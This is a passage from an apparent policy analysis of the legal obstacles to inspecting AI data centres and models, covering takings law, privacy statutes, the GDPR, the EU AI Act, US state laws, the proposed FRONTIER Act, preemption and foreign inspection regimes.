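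The case does not prevent a regulator from examining secrets, but the government could owe compensation if it discloses them or uses them in a way it had promised not to. If Congress promised AI developers confidentiality and an inspector then passed their weights to a competitor, the compensation could run to billions of dollars.

Congress could try to avoid this by stating in advance that it will share certain material, for example with foreign inspectors. In the last of the three periods, Monsanto had in effect accepted disclosure in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a similar benefit, because selling one's own produce is an ordinary use of property. Whether training a large model is more like selling pesticides or selling raisins is an open question. A verifier that re-runs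 samples on the operator's premises and takes away only the result would largely avoid that question.

### Reading customers' traffic

An operator can consent to an inspection of its own records, but much of the traffic in a data centre belongs to its customers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that provide communication or computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages, with exceptions such as consent and emergencies. In practice, American investigators get a warrant when they want the contents. The Wiretap Act protects messages in transit, where a network tap would copy them.

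Congress wrote both laws long before chatbots existed, and it is unsettled how they apply to a prompt. The AI company may count as a service provider that stores a customer's message, or as the message's intended recipient, in which case it could itself consent to disclosure. A company that only rents out chips has a weaker case for consenting on behalf of its tenants' customers. Developers could ask customers for consent in their terms of service, but a statute that specifically authorised verification would be a far more secure legal basis.

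The design of the check matters too. With Cankaya's taps and sealed room, nobody outside the company would see a prompt, so a court might conclude that the company had not disclosed it, though no court has considered such a system.

European law is stricter about who may order the check. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, and a legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or member-state law. Under Article 48, an order from a foreign court or regulator does not by itself justify sending data abroad unless it rests on an international agreement. An American regulator that demanded Europeans' conversations from an American provider could therefore force the company to break either American or European law. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

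The GDPR also requires companies to use no more personal data than they need. Random sampling fits this principle, since 3,000 re-run replies expose far fewer people than an archive of every conversation.

### What regulators can already demand

The European Union has the broadest powers over advanced models in late 2026. Article 91 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to demand a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able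 to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

Neither article gives inspectors the power to enter a data centre. The AI Act does not cover research on a model before it reaches the market, so a developer may be able to keep a model in its laboratory for months before the Commission can examine it. The Act also exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military or national security purposes.

American states rely more on companies' own reports. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A violation can cost up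 to $1 million. The law does not require an outside audit or give officials the right to test a model themselves.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's model, with the same computation and revenue thresholds, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois is the third state with such a law, SB 315. The legislature had already passed it when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared state laws with a federal draft.

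That draft led to the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would go much further than California's law. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, all of which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations:

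| Tier | Revenue and AI spending, with affiliates, over 36 months | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Public report on each new model |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending | Annual independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

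The verification organisation could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. Refusing to comply could cost the developer $10 million a day. The developer would be entitled to a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify its order.

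Trahan's summary provides for no such hearing when a developer objects to a verifier's request for records, although a violation could cost $1 million a day. After *Patel*, a developer might argue that it must have a chance to object before the fines begin. The government could answer that the verifier is a private firm that the developer hires. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the bill.

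Even the FRONTIER Act would leave a large gap for verification methods that need access to chips. It regulates companies that develop models, with thresholds based on what they train and spend. Its summary does not provide for meters or taps, and it would place no duties on a cloud company that only rents out chips. A verifier could ask a developer for its records of a training run, but would have no right to check them against the data centre's electricity use.

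### Can Washington override the states?

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict or when Congress reserves a field for federal regulation. So far, Congress has not done so for advanced AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2 December 2026) still described the states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation.

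The Trump administration has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to do this. Colorado rewrote its AI law before a court could rule on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

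An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's law remains in force unless a court or Congress intervenes. But political pressure can stop new laws from passing. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate.

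The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's July summary named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. In November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, she proposed a floor instead, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes. A floor would be better for verification than a ban on stricter state laws, because a state could add powers that Congress left out, such as metering.

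### A promise without powers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives no one a right to inspect anything. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page text in September 2026. It says only that the signatories "believe" each company "should" have four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the companies use the firmer word "will" only for a commitment to meet regularly and discuss standards.

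A former negotiator for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, wrote the article. By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord meets none of these requirements. A more precise promise could have had some legal force even without a new statute, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive customers about their practices. It would be very difficult to prove that a company does not believe what it says it believes.

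The accord may still make it easier for companies to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. But those arrangements are contractual, so evaluators get only the access the company agrees to.

### Inspectors from abroad

An agreement between governments does not by itself give inspectors the right to enter a private company's site. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and passed a separate law in 1998 to let international inspectors into American factories. That law is the best available model for AI inspections. Under it, officials first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials can get an administrative warrant by showing that the convention covers the site and that the inspectors selected it properly. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search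 warrant based on probable cause.

This would make it legally easy to carry out routine checks of declared AI data centres but hard to check suspected secret ones. A foreign government might have only a satellite image and an anonymous tip, and a judge could find that insufficient. No treaty can remove this difficulty, because the leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) states that an international agreement cannot override the Constitution.

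The 1998 law also lets companies claim compensation from the United States if an international inspector takes their property or reveals confidential information such as trade secrets. An AI agreement would probably need a similar guarantee, although the possible losses would be much larger.

Its treatment of military sites is a poorer model. The President may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security. The FRONTIER Act similarly excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. An AI agreement that allowed such refusals would leave military data centres as a loophole. The obstacle to closing it is that neither government wants its own military sites inspected. The Fourth Amendment doesn't prevent these inspections, because the government can consent to an inspection of its own buildings.

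Export controls create another problem for foreign inspectors. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, and a visual inspection can count as a release. Counting racks would probably reveal no controlled technology, but studying a chip's design might. The rules already make an exception for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Commerce Department could write one for AI inspections.

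Equipment for inspections in China may be harder to exempt. American inspectors would have to bring advanced chips into China to equip a sealed room like Cankaya's. Lau and colleagues report that a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. Without an exception, such a ban could also block verification equipment. Inspectors could use older chips, but re-running samples would take longer.

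China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The government could grant that approval, so the law would be an obstacle mainly if the government opposed the inspection.

Talks between the US and Chinese governments are at an early stage. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China on advanced AI. Neither gives inspectors from one country any rights in the other.

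### What a statute can change

Some of these obstacles would disappear if Congress passed a law. Others require another government's agreement, and a few would remain whatever Congress did.

| Obstacle | What could remove it |
|---|---|
| No specific right to enter or meter AI data centres | A statute that provides for warrants |
| No general duty to log what chips compute | A statute |
| American privacy laws that protect customers' messages | A statute, within the limits of the Fourth Amendment |
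| Conflict between American orders and the GDPR | An agreement with the European Union |
| Export controls on what foreign inspectors see and bring | A new exception in the Commerce Department's rules, unless Congress forbids it |
| No access for foreign inspectors to American sites | An international agreement and a statute to carry it out |
| No access for American inspectors to Chinese sites | An agreement with China |
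| The operator's right to object before a penalty | Nothing, except in a closely regulated industry |
| Compensation for trade secrets that the government takes | Nothing, though careful handling can avoid the cost |

The two constitutional limits require the government to follow a procedure and sometimes to pay, but they do not prevent it from metering a data centre, sampling its logs or re-running its work. The need for probable cause in challenge inspections is a more serious obstacle, because it would protect the sites a foreign government knew least about.

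The political requirements are harder to meet. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Democrats will hold 56 of its 100 seats in the new Congress, so they would need at least 11 Republicans. A domestic inspection law would normally need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need only four Republicans. However, the President could veto it.
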